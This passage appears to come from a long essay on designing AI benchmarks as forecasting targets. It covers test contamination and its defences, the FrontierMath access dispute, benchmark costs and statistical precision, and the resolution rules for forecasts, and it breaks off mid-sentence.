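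Later studies of this kind have been less convincing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on versions that GPT-4o had reworded. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the reworded questions, which looks like a sign of memorization. But GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points, perhaps because it had written the new wording, or by chance, since there were so few questions. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate how much contamination raised MMLU scores, but they multiply accuracy by the share of questions they found online and then by 0.4, so the estimate depends on that multiplier and isn't a measured effect.

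### What a leak means for a forecast

How leakage affects a forecast depends on the forecasting question. If the Retort question is about the highest score on the maintainers' results page, a score that a model got partly from memory still counts unless the rules exclude it. A good forecaster then has to predict leaks as well as progress in chemistry.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the best score will pass 90% if the problems stay private, a 60% chance if someone posts the solutions, and a 30% chance that someone will. Her forecast should be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%, or 25%. Another forecaster who ignored leaks and answered 10% might understand AI and chemistry just as well, but would do worse if the solutions leaked.

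If the forecast is about ability, the leak is an error that can distort the trend as well as the final score. Suppose that, without leaked answers, the best system could solve 40% of Retort last year and can solve 50% now. If a fifth of the answers leaked in between and the new model has memorized all of them, it will score 60%. Progress will appear to have been twice as fast as it was, and anyone who extends the trend will carry the error into next year's forecast.

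### Defences and their weaknesses

A private set prevents direct contamination as long as everyone who has it keeps it secret. This is difficult because testing a company's model usually means sending every question to the company's computers. The testers don't send the answers, but the company could pay experts to work them out. A contract can forbid this, though the testers would have trouble finding out if the company broke it. Private sets also make published results harder for other researchers to verify.

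If the questions must be public, the builders can put a *marker string*, a long random code, in every file. Developers can then remove any document that contains the code before training. If a model can later complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. BIG-bench included such a marker, and OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake. This method works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when someone copies a question without the code. Encrypting the files and printing the password next to the download link keeps automatic crawlers from reading the questions, but this also fails once someone posts the decrypted contents.

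Some builders instead keep adding questions written after the models' training cutoffs. The models can't have trained on these questions, provided developers report the cutoffs honestly. But adding questions is a lot of work, and Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that a changing test makes it hard to follow progress over time. A score might fall just because the new questions are harder.

The builders can correct for this by *linking* the versions, which means using the scores of models tested on both to put all scores on one scale. Suppose an old model scored 40% on last year's questions and 30% on this year's. On the logistic curve from earlier sections, this year's questions are harder by ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 0.44 units. A new model that scores 50% on this year's questions would therefore have scored about 61% on last year's. But if the old model had seen some of last year's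 questions in training, part of its ten-point drop came from not having seen this year's, so the linking models should have training cutoffs before both versions.

Builders can also generate variants of existing questions, for example by having a program fill in new names and numbers, so that a model that has memorized one version can't reuse the answer. This works well for arithmetic but less well for a question about one particular chemical reaction. The model may still have learned the pattern from thousands of similar problems, and a change that looks harmless can alter the difficulty.

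Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, applied the idea to tests in which a model answers questions about a supplied document. When they removed the document, GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, one of these tests. They then had a model rewrite the relevant passages to contradict what models had already learned, in one example changing Dubai to Mars. Scores fell on most of the tests, by as much as 30% for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA.

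Not all of that fall is evidence that the models had memorized the test. A model can learn a fact about Dubai without having seen the question, and may then answer from that fact even when the document contradicts it. Scores fell less when Fang and colleagues used random replacements instead of deliberately contradictory ones. Simple rewording gave mixed results, with Qwen3-8B losing 33 points on one test and Phi-4 gaining 17. The rewritten tests probably measure something slightly different from the originals, namely whether a model relies on the document it is given.

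For a forecast with a fixed end date, the builders can seal the whole dataset until that date. They put the finished questions, answers and grading program in one file and publish the file's *hash*, a short string that a standard formula computes from its contents. Changing a single character would give a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. On the resolution date, the builders open the file, test the eligible models and publish everything. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the builders didn't alter the questions to suit the result. The builders should hash the file as a whole, because if a short answer had its own hash, someone could find the answer by hashing every possible answer until one matched.

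The hash doesn't prove that the questions were good or that nobody leaked them. A sealed set also goes out of date. If a Retort problem relies on an unpublished result from 2026, a chemist may publish it in 2027, and a model released in 2028 may have read the article. Sealing also gives forecasters no trend unless the builders first run older models whose weights are public. They can run these on their own computers without sending the questions to anybody, but once they test a company's model over the internet, they can no longer be sure that the questions are secret. Sealing works best for a single forecast a year or two ahead.

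Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more ambitious format, in which builders publish a test that models can take but can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, it computes a set of numbers for each word and keeps them in memory while it writes its answer. The builders would publish these numbers without the words, along with the answer in plain text. A model can continue from the stored numbers, but ordinary training needs the words. The format has to meet three requirements:

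1. Recovering the original text from the numbers must be impractical.
2. A model must answer from the numbers about as well as it would from the text.
3. Builders must be able to convert the numbers for use in other models, since each model has its own internal code.

To meet the third requirement, Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest encoding the test with one widely used model, then using a small plain-text sample to fit a mathematical translation from that encoding to each new model. This would add a source of error for forecasters, because a score could rise when the translation improved even if the models didn't. Companies that offer their models only over the internet would also have to agree to accept encoded input.

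The first requirement looks difficult too. In a standard model, the numbers that the first layer stores for a word depend only on that word and its position. Someone with a copy of the encoding model could therefore recover the question by trying every word in the vocabulary until the numbers matched. The builders would have to disguise that layer without making the model's answers worse. An older method is safer for a dataset that has to work in the next few years.

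### Who may see FrontierMath

The privacy of a question set depends on the agreement with its funder. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, its contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score that December. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but didn't explain until January 2025 that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions.

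Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Some might have refused to take part if they had known. Meyer's Fortune article, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (2025), covered the criticism as a scandal.

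Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. Critics objected that the agreement was only verbal and that nobody outside OpenAI could check it. They also argued that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If it runs the test on many experimental models and keeps the training methods that score best, it will gradually fit its models to the test. The other companies couldn't do this with FrontierMath, so even if OpenAI kept the agreement, o3's score wasn't quite comparable with theirs.

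Epoch AI admitted it should have pushed for more openness. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work, and it prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Until those problems were ready, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score.

The withheld problems later provided a way to look for an unfair advantage. In the original version, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. OpenAI's models got these scores on the two groups:

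| Model and tier | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that the GPT-5.2 Pro result shows no evidence of overfitting, and Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. Those conclusions are fair, but the comparison could have missed substantial overfitting. On Tiers 1 to 3, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true advantage could have been zero or more than 20 points.

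On Tier 4, scores were instead higher on the withheld problems, which is odd because having the solutions to the others is unlikely to make a model worse. The withheld problems may have been easier, or fewer of them may have had wrong answer keys. Other companies' models had seen neither group, so comparing their gap with this one would show how much of it came from the problems themselves.

Later results suggest that access to the questions gave OpenAI no lasting lead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, although Anthropic had no access. These results don't show whether o3's score was inflated in 2024, when a few points mattered more to forecasters.

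Epoch AI has set different terms for its newer collection of unsolved problems. It sells access to the programs that check solutions on the same terms to everyone, and promises not to give any organisation exclusive access. A forecast target needs a similar rule from the start. If one company has to pay for the dataset, the builders should at least withhold a randomly chosen part of the dataset from that company and publish the terms before anyone makes a forecast.

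### Secrecy and outside checking

Every measure that keeps a test away from models also keeps it away from people who might find its mistakes. Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam on 24 January 2025. By 24 July, outsiders had reported errors in a large share of its chemistry and biology answers, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), which describes FutureHouse's audit. Epoch AI dates the private set for FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 to 28 February 2025 and published the corrected version on 12 June 2026, more than 15 months later. Our World in Data dates Tier 4 to 1 July 2025, so its correction took just under a year.

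Two cases are too few to establish a general rule. FutureHouse could check the exam's answers against published research, whereas Epoch AI had to redo the mathematics, with help from AI systems that might not have been good enough a year earlier. Publishing questions also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them for errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out a meaningless formula in the first public sample problem, which apparently nobody had reported before. The problem's author confirmed the mistake.

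The contract made checking harder than necessary because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems and answers with anyone else, including outside auditors. Builders of a forecast target should keep the right to bring in auditors without another party's permission. Each auditor adds some risk of a leak, but if ten auditors each have a 1% chance of leaking the set, the total risk is only about 10%. That risk seems acceptable when the alternative may be a test with faults in 42% of its problems.

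Builders can also publish a random sample and keep the rest private. Suppose the makers of Retort release 50 of their 400 problems, and outsiders find that five are faulty. Outsiders can then tell, without seeing the other 350, that the error rate for the whole set is probably between 4% and 21%. FrontierMath has twelve public problems, which is too few for such an estimate. If a tenth of a dataset's problems were faulty, a random sample of twelve would still have a 28% chance of containing none of them.

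The published sample can also help detect contamination later. If new models improve much more on the 50 public problems than on the 350 private ones, the public ones have probably ended up in their training data. With only 50 public problems, though, the difference would have to reach about 15 percentage points before the builders could rule out chance.

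## How many questions to buy and how to spend the budget

With only 50 public problems, the makers of Retort could mistake a leak for chance, because a score on a small set depends heavily on which problems happen to be in it. With *n* independent items and a score of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), as before. About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors of what the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. The error is largest at a score of 50%:

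| Dataset | Items | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 43 | 7.6 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, corrected | 295 | 2.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1.0 point |

Going from 43 items to 295 cuts the standard error by 4.7 points, and adding another 2,205 cuts it by only 1.9. A few hundred items are therefore enough for most forecasts of an overall score. Thousands make sense if the builders also want scores for separate subjects. A score on the roughly 175 chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has a standard error of 3.8 points.

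### Repeated runs and related items

The formula includes random variation both in the choice of items and in the model's answers to them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with an example in which a model's chance of solving an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A third of the variance then comes from the choice of items and two thirds from the answers. With 400 items, the standard error is 1.4 points from the choice of items and 2.0 points from the answers, which combine to 2.5 points.

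A forecast of the score on Retort version 1 is subject only to the second kind of error, because the items are fixed. That error can still be substantial, and in this example the difference between two runs of the same model would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating such errors, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

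Running each item four times and averaging the results halves the error from randomness in the model's answers, so the total error falls from 2.5 points to 1.8. More runs can't bring it below 1.4, which is the error from the choice of items. Treating the 1,600 answers as independent would understate the total error at 1.25. Switching off the model's randomness doesn't help. In Miller's true-or-false example, doing so makes the model certain to get each item right or certain to get it wrong, which triples the variance from the choice of items.

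Repeated runs add little information on items that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved one Erdős problem in all six attempts and another in all four. Only three of the 68 problems had mixed results, although the attempts varied in budget and software, and some problems were attempted only once or twice.

Scores on a set of related questions are less precise than scores on the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after allowing for this, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. Builders who buy five questions about each of 80 reactions, because the additional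 questions about a reaction are quick to write, may get much less information than 400 independent questions would provide.

Comparisons between two models are more precise than the formula suggests if both answer the same items. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the models tend to find the same items hard. The standard error of the difference is then 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 if the errors were independent. Forecasters can therefore measure a year's gain more precisely by reusing the same items than by drawing a new sample.

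None of this helps with errors in the answer key. If a fifth of the items are faulty, buying more items with the same error rate makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### What it costs to build a dataset

Grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks give some idea of what a whole project costs. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 for a Princeton benchmark of software engineering (dated May 2024 in Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*). Its grant to Carnegie Mellon was $547,452, for web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants.

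Open Philanthropy's four other grants from the same call varied more widely. The largest were $2,937,000 to Stanford and $2,077,350 to New York University, both for cybersecurity. A second grant to Princeton provided $863,143 for an AI research benchmark, and Berkeley received $739,866 for a software engineering benchmark. The six grants total $8.2 million. We can't calculate a price per item from them, because a team also has to pay for salaries and software, and most of that spending is needed however many tasks it writes.

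Humanity's Last Exam looks much cheaper. Its $500,000 prize pool comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 questions. That is low partly because most questions won no prize. The figure also leaves out staff, computing and review. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the 650 to 3,250 hours estimated earlier for first-round review would add $26 to $130 per question.

Commissioned math problems cost more. Under the terms in Epoch AI's early advertisement for question writers, a question would cost between $380 and $1,400, depending on its difficulty and how fast the author works. Fifty Tier 4 problems at $7,500 each would cost $375,000, not counting meetings and later corrections. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham called GPQA a more expensive benchmark that was worth the money, but he didn't say how much it cost.

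Human baselines can cost as much as the questions. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation paid each player $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed. Players tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $13 before bonuses.

Timing people on long professional tasks is expensive. METR's original human attempts took 2,529 hours, which would cost about $250,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. METR's suite may soon need tasks that take 640 hours, and a single attempt at one would cost $64,000. If half the attempts failed, as they did on METR's longer tasks, each successful one would cost $128,000. A builder with less than a million dollars can't time many tasks that long.

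Money also can't remove every delay. Mathematicians can write problems in parallel for Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, but Burnham reviews all of them himself. Tom Adamczewski, who built MirrorCode, guesses that AI tools roughly double his speed, though he stresses how uncertain that is.

### What it costs to run one

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. That paid for 21,730 task attempts, at an average of about $1.84 each, but costs varied widely. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analysed costs from the same leaderboard and found that one task from SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the software around it. A run of GAIA, a 165-task test of general assistants, typically cost $140, but the most expensive run cost $2,829.

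Running the newest models on the hardest tests costs far more. ARC Prize spent $26,098 to run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its highest reasoning setting. With the same software and no reasoning, the run cost more, at $49,791, and the score fell from 62.7% to 35.2%. With software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning, the run at the highest setting cost $17,332.

With a limit of $300 on each of its 68 problems, FrontierMath Erdős should cost at most $20,400 per model. Astra's run probably cost more, because it could overspend while its prices weren't yet public. Adamczewski and Bloom give the run's cost as roughly $20,000, but they also say that attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. If that applies to all 65 failures, the run cost about $37,000. A builder who plans to test models before their prices are public should keep money in reserve.

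Builders also have to allow for rising costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified or AIME rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Reaching any fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. Across all models, run costs stayed flat or rose.

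If a run costs $2,000 today, those rates imply a cost in two years of $18,000 at the low end and $648,000 at the high end. The high figure isn't a sensible basis for a budget, because the samples contained only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Still, a builder who reserves only $2,000 for the final run may be unable to settle the forecast. A spending limit in the forecasting question's rules makes the cost predictable. Testing older models is comparatively cheap, so builders can usually afford to show forecasters the past trend.

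The total cost of a dataset with *n* items is

*n*(*b* + *MKr*)

where *b* is the cost of building an item, *M* is the number of models tested, *K* is the number of attempts per item and *r* is the cost of an attempt. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, the most precise score for a given budget comes from setting *K* to about √(2*b*/(*Mr*)). With items that cost $600 to build, 20 models and $2 per attempt, that is five or six attempts. At $300 per attempt, the formula gives less than one, so the builders should run each item once. Testing would then cost $6,000 per item, ten times as much as building it, and skimping on the answer key would make little sense.

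Running only part of a dataset saves money. Ndzomga proposes using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems solved, which reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Rankings from the selected tasks closely matched rankings from the full benchmarks, but predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable when the software changed. Since forecast questions are usually about the actual score, builders could use the smaller set to find the two or three strongest systems, then run those on the full dataset.

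### One budget, spent two ways

Suppose the makers of Retort have $240,000 for questions. All the prices and error rates here are invented. They can buy 600 unchecked items at $400 each, or 400 items with a further $200 spent on checking each one:

| | 600 unchecked items | 400 checked items |
|---|---|---|
| Key errors | 20% (120 items) | 5% (20 items) |
| Sound items | 480 | 380 |
| Standard error at a score of 50% | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
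| Highest score for a correct solver | 80% | 95% |
| Score when a system solves 20% of the sound items | 16% | 19% |
| Score when it solves 50% | 40% | 47.5% |
| Score when it solves 90% | 72% | 85.5% |

The larger, unchecked set reduces the sampling error by half a point. But a system that solves 90% of the sound items scores 18 points too low on it, compared with 4.5 points too low on the checked set. At that level of performance, the sampling error is about 1.8 points for both sets.

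If the builders knew that exactly 20% of the unchecked items were faulty, they could correct the score by dividing it by 0.8, but they usually can't know the error rate without checking. If it might be anywhere from 10% to 30%, a system that scores 72% could be solving anywhere from 80% to 100% of the sound items. If the checked set's error rate is between 2% and 8%, a system that scores 85.5% is solving between 87% and 93% of them. A forecaster could judge whether much progress remained only from the checked set.

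The unchecked set would be good enough for ranking models, because errors in the answer key affect rankings much less than scores. It might even be better for this, because it has 100 more sound items on which the models can differ. It would also be good enough for a short-term forecast that starts from a very low score. When a system solves 20% of the sound items, key errors lower its score on the unchecked set by four points, which matters little if forecasters disagree about whether next year's score will be 15% or 50%.

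The choice also depends on how many errors a check would find. If 7% of the unchecked items were faulty and checking reduced that only to 5%, the extra 200 items would be the better purchase. Retort's makers could estimate the error rate by first paying $10,000 to check 50 items. If ten were faulty, the rate for the whole set would probably be between 10% and 34%, and checking would clearly be worth the money.

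They shouldn't spend the whole $240,000 on questions, though. At $20 per attempt, one run costs $12,000 with 600 questions and $8,000 with 400, so the smaller set also leaves more money for testing.

### Commissioned, crowd-sourced or unsolved

The ways of obtaining questions described earlier have different costs and weaknesses:

| | Commissioned experts | Open crowd-sourcing | Unsolved problems |
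|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $400 to $7,500 per item in authors' fees | $200 per item in prizes, plus review | Low if formal statements already exist; up to $300 per attempt to run |
| Expected key errors | 42% in FrontierMath before correction | 15% to 29% in Humanity's Last Exam, depending on the audit | No answer key, but statements or checking programs can be faulty |
| Breadth | One field or a few | More than 100 subjects | Problems whose solutions a computer can check |
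| Secrecy | Possible, at the cost of outside checking | Harder, because many contributors know some questions | Unnecessary until someone publishes a solution |
| Useful life | 14 months for Tier 4, about two years for GPQA | Nearly two years so far, over two versions | Unknown; 17 of 68 Erdős problems fell within three months |

The error rates come from only one dataset of each kind, so they don't show that commissioned questions are worse than crowd-sourced ones. FrontierMath's problems were unusually hard to check, and independent solvers should reduce the errors in both kinds of dataset. The difference in breadth is more likely to hold for other datasets. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems in mathematics require a general proof, not an object that an ordinary program could check. Using Lean makes more problems eligible, but only conjectures that its existing library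 can express.

A benchmark can include hundreds of unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe OEIS Open, which contains 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, all translated into Lean by an AI system. Nobody is sure how much these conjectures matter, but a set this large would give a more precise score than 68 famous problems, and perhaps an earlier sign of progress.

For a forecast of one professional ability over two or three years, most of the money seems best spent on commissioned questions with independent solvers. An open call makes more sense for a forecast of knowledge across many subjects. Unsolved problems are a useful addition when the best systems may soon solve every question experts can write, but using only unsolved problems is risky because the score may stay near zero for the entire forecast.

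### Small tests run often

The same money could instead pay for a cheap test that runs every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of just over 100 short tasks in 11 groups, such as identifying a bird, decoding a word or reading the titles on a photographed bookshelf. The questions are private, and a program checks whether each answer matches exactly. A full run on 16 models takes up to an hour and costs about $50. Even at that price, the team tests the most expensive models only weekly or every two weeks.

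At $50 a day, a year of testing would cost $18,250, less than ARC Prize's single $26,098 run. But the results are noisy. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and which model scored higher changed from test to test. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that such swings may mean models improve or get worse after release, but chance could easily explain these changes. With about 100 tasks and Miller's spread of difficulty, chance would move each score by about four points, and the better of two models a point apart would score lower more than 40% of the time.

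Daily runs can still detect larger changes. In a trial in July, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model around the same time. Two single runs are unlikely to show clearly that a model's ability on these tasks has fallen by five points, because the difference between them has an error of nearly six points. Comparing the average of seven daily runs before the change with the average of seven after it reduces that error to about two points. This helps a forecaster who needs to know whether a company has altered a model without changing its name, but a test of everyday tasks won't show when AI can do a chemist's work.

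A small test can also save money on a large one, so Epoch AI's Burnham advises trying a few of the hardest tasks first. If the makers of Retort spent $10,000 on 25 difficult problems and found that current systems already solved nearly all of them, they would still have $230,000 for a harder test.

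## Writing the rules that settle the forecast

Even if Retort's makers buy 400 sound problems and keep them secret, forecasters could still argue about the result. Their short question from earlier gave a date, a description of the eligible systems and a page to consult. Several past forecasts ran into trouble over details that a question this short leaves open.

### Tools, attempts and budgets

In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run Python programs. The best score that June had been 69.6%, which Metaculus used to settle its 2023 forecast. A forecaster asked whether the new score would count towards later questions, since the wording of the Metaculus question didn't exclude it. Someone who had helped collect MATH's human scores replied that it wouldn't, because a comment posted under the question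 in early 2022 had ruled out calculators.

He argued that many competition problems become much easier with a powerful calculator. A program can try a thousand possible answers and keep the one that works, so the score would measure the ability to write a short script. The people who provided the human scores also hadn't used calculators. A critic replied that the tool runs on the same hardware as the model, and that the model could in theory contain its own calculator. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different forecast targets, and forecasters shouldn't have to read the comments to find out which one they are predicting.

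The dispute did not affect the question that Metaculus settled at the start of 2025, because the best score by then was 94.8%. But a question that closed in late August 2023 would have had two possible answers almost 15 points apart.

The number of attempts caused a similar problem in the AI Digest survey. OpenAI had reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for a pre-release version of o3, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't count the score because it was the best of five attempts. A programmer at work usually can't see the hidden tests, so she wouldn't know which of five fixes to submit. They did accept the best of many attempts on RE-Bench, because the people who took that test could also see their scores as they worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting score of 0.61 was the best of 128 half-hour attempts.

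The excluded o3 score may still have influenced the forecasts. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the starting score for people who answered after the o3 announcement, and some respondents reasoned from it. That could partly explain why the median forecast was too high. Organisers should list the well-known scores that don't count next to the one that does.

The survey also limited spending. According to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, which reproduces the RE-Bench rules, a system could spend no more on computing than a person would be paid to do the same task equally well. Claude's 128 attempts cost about $1,300, so they qualified. The organisers didn't know what o3's run had cost when it scored 24% on FrontierMath, so they had to estimate the cost and marked the score as unconfirmed. A fixed dollar limit, like the $300 per problem in FrontierMath Erdős, is easier to check,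 but forecasters then have to allow for the same $300 buying more computing each year.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the evaluation protocol can matter. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra, each with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

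| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 37 points apart. Even with no reasoning, Astra with the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with the Standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's claim that these settings matter.

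ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that the other settings match how people actually use its models. ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of score. For a forecast of the trend, the Standard harness is the better choice because the earlier official scores used it and scores under it still have room to improve.

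Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models on the same harness, the gain was 55 points. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made the same comparison as the other outlets.

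A question should also specify either the reasoning setting or that the highest score at any setting counts. Taking the highest of several scores tends to select a lucky run. With the Provider Adapter, "high" beat "max" by 1.3 points, which may be due to chance.

### Who runs the test

Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average score of 55%. Epoch thinks different settings caused the gap, but it can't be sure which ones because testers often don't report their prompts.

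Other choices can have effects as large as this. Epoch AI found that changing the software around the model changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. One model performed the same at all three reasoning levels because the company hosting it did not receive the requested setting. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

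The RE-Bench forecast for 2025 had a larger gap of this kind, because the result of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro's scores on only five of the seven tasks. Manifold's version of the question used 1.0 and 1.2 as boundaries between possible answers, so the two missing tasks could have changed which answer was correct. The full average would have been below 1.0 if Gemini had averaged less than 0.68 on those two tasks, and above 1.2 if it had averaged more than 1.38. Counting them as zero would have given an average of 0.81.

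Naming one evaluator in advance avoids most of these disputes. The evaluator should publish the whole protocol, as Epoch AI does for FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) specifies the versions of eight Python libraries and a 30-second limit on each use of the Python tool. The evaluator also needs a rule for problems it fails to run and enough money to test the leading systems.

### Deadlines and corrections

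Minerva's 50.3% on MATH came out on the last day of the forecast, so the wording "by 30 June" resolved the question at 50.3%, while "before 30 June" would have resolved it at about 7%. Writing the exact hour and time zone into the question settles which answer is right, but the result still depends on one day.

It helps to ask about several dates, as the Hypermind contest did. Forecasters could also predict the average of the records at the end of each month. For the year to June 2022, that average would have been about 11% with Minerva and 7% without it, but few people want to know the average record over a year.

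The evaluator also needs time after the deadline. Epoch AI found that faults at the companies hosting a model are the biggest source of errors in its tests, and that they affect new models most. The first score of a system released in the last week of December is therefore the least reliable.

Some errors are discovered even later. The correction that raised the 2025 OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% put it above the 72.4% that computer science students had scored on the original tasks. If a forecasting question had asked whether AI would beat the students by the end of 2025, the correction would have changed the answer from "no" to "yes", by a margin of less than one task. Even the corrected answer would have been doubtful, because the students took the test before its tasks changed.

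Rerunning OSWorld may not settle a dispute over grading, because about 10% of its tasks rely on live data from the web. The evaluator should save every response so that it can correct the grading without rerunning the models. It should also set a date after which corrections no longer affect the forecast. Otherwise a question can remain unresolved indefinitely. The Metaculus question on MATH still had no answer months after it closed.

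### When the target disappears

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion to "high" by the end of 2025, and the median forecast was 40%. In April, OpenAI adopted a new rating system with no persuasion category, so the organisers couldn't settle the question.

The same change affected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unsettled too, because OpenAI now tracked the risk differently, but the final results counted it as "yes". A forecaster who had given "yes" a 30% chance therefore had a Brier penalty of 0.49 instead of none. The survey's questions about cybersecurity and model autonomy avoided the problem because OpenAI's models had crossed both thresholds before April. A question about a threshold should settle as soon as a system crosses it.

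Cancelling a question when the company drops the category can change the best forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that a model will reach the "high" rating. She also expects the company to drop the category in half of those cases, and never otherwise. Of every 100 such questions, 20 would end in "yes", 60 in "no" and 20 in cancellation. Leaving out the cancelled questions, her best forecast is 20/80, or 25%, rather than 40%. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion to avoid a "high" rating. It said it would handle the risk through other policies.

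The makers of a dataset can prevent most cancellations by giving a sealed copy to a second organisation, which can run the test if the first evaluator stops.

### Putting two versions on one scale

The makers may also replace a dataset while a forecast is open. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined this problem in an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to 12 August 2026. It is a preprint by a single author, and its 62 systems are a selection, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. It does give a useful account of what a score depends on. Slightly simplified, its equation is

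*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

where *Y* is the score, *θ* is the model's ability, *p* is the prompting or agent protocol, *r* is the computing budget, *j* is the method of grading and *ε* is random error. The function *h* belongs to one version of one benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, *p* changed while *θ* stayed the same. When a benchmark gets a new version, *h* changes, and the same ability can produce a different score.

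To compare two versions, an analyst can test the same systems on both and fit the line

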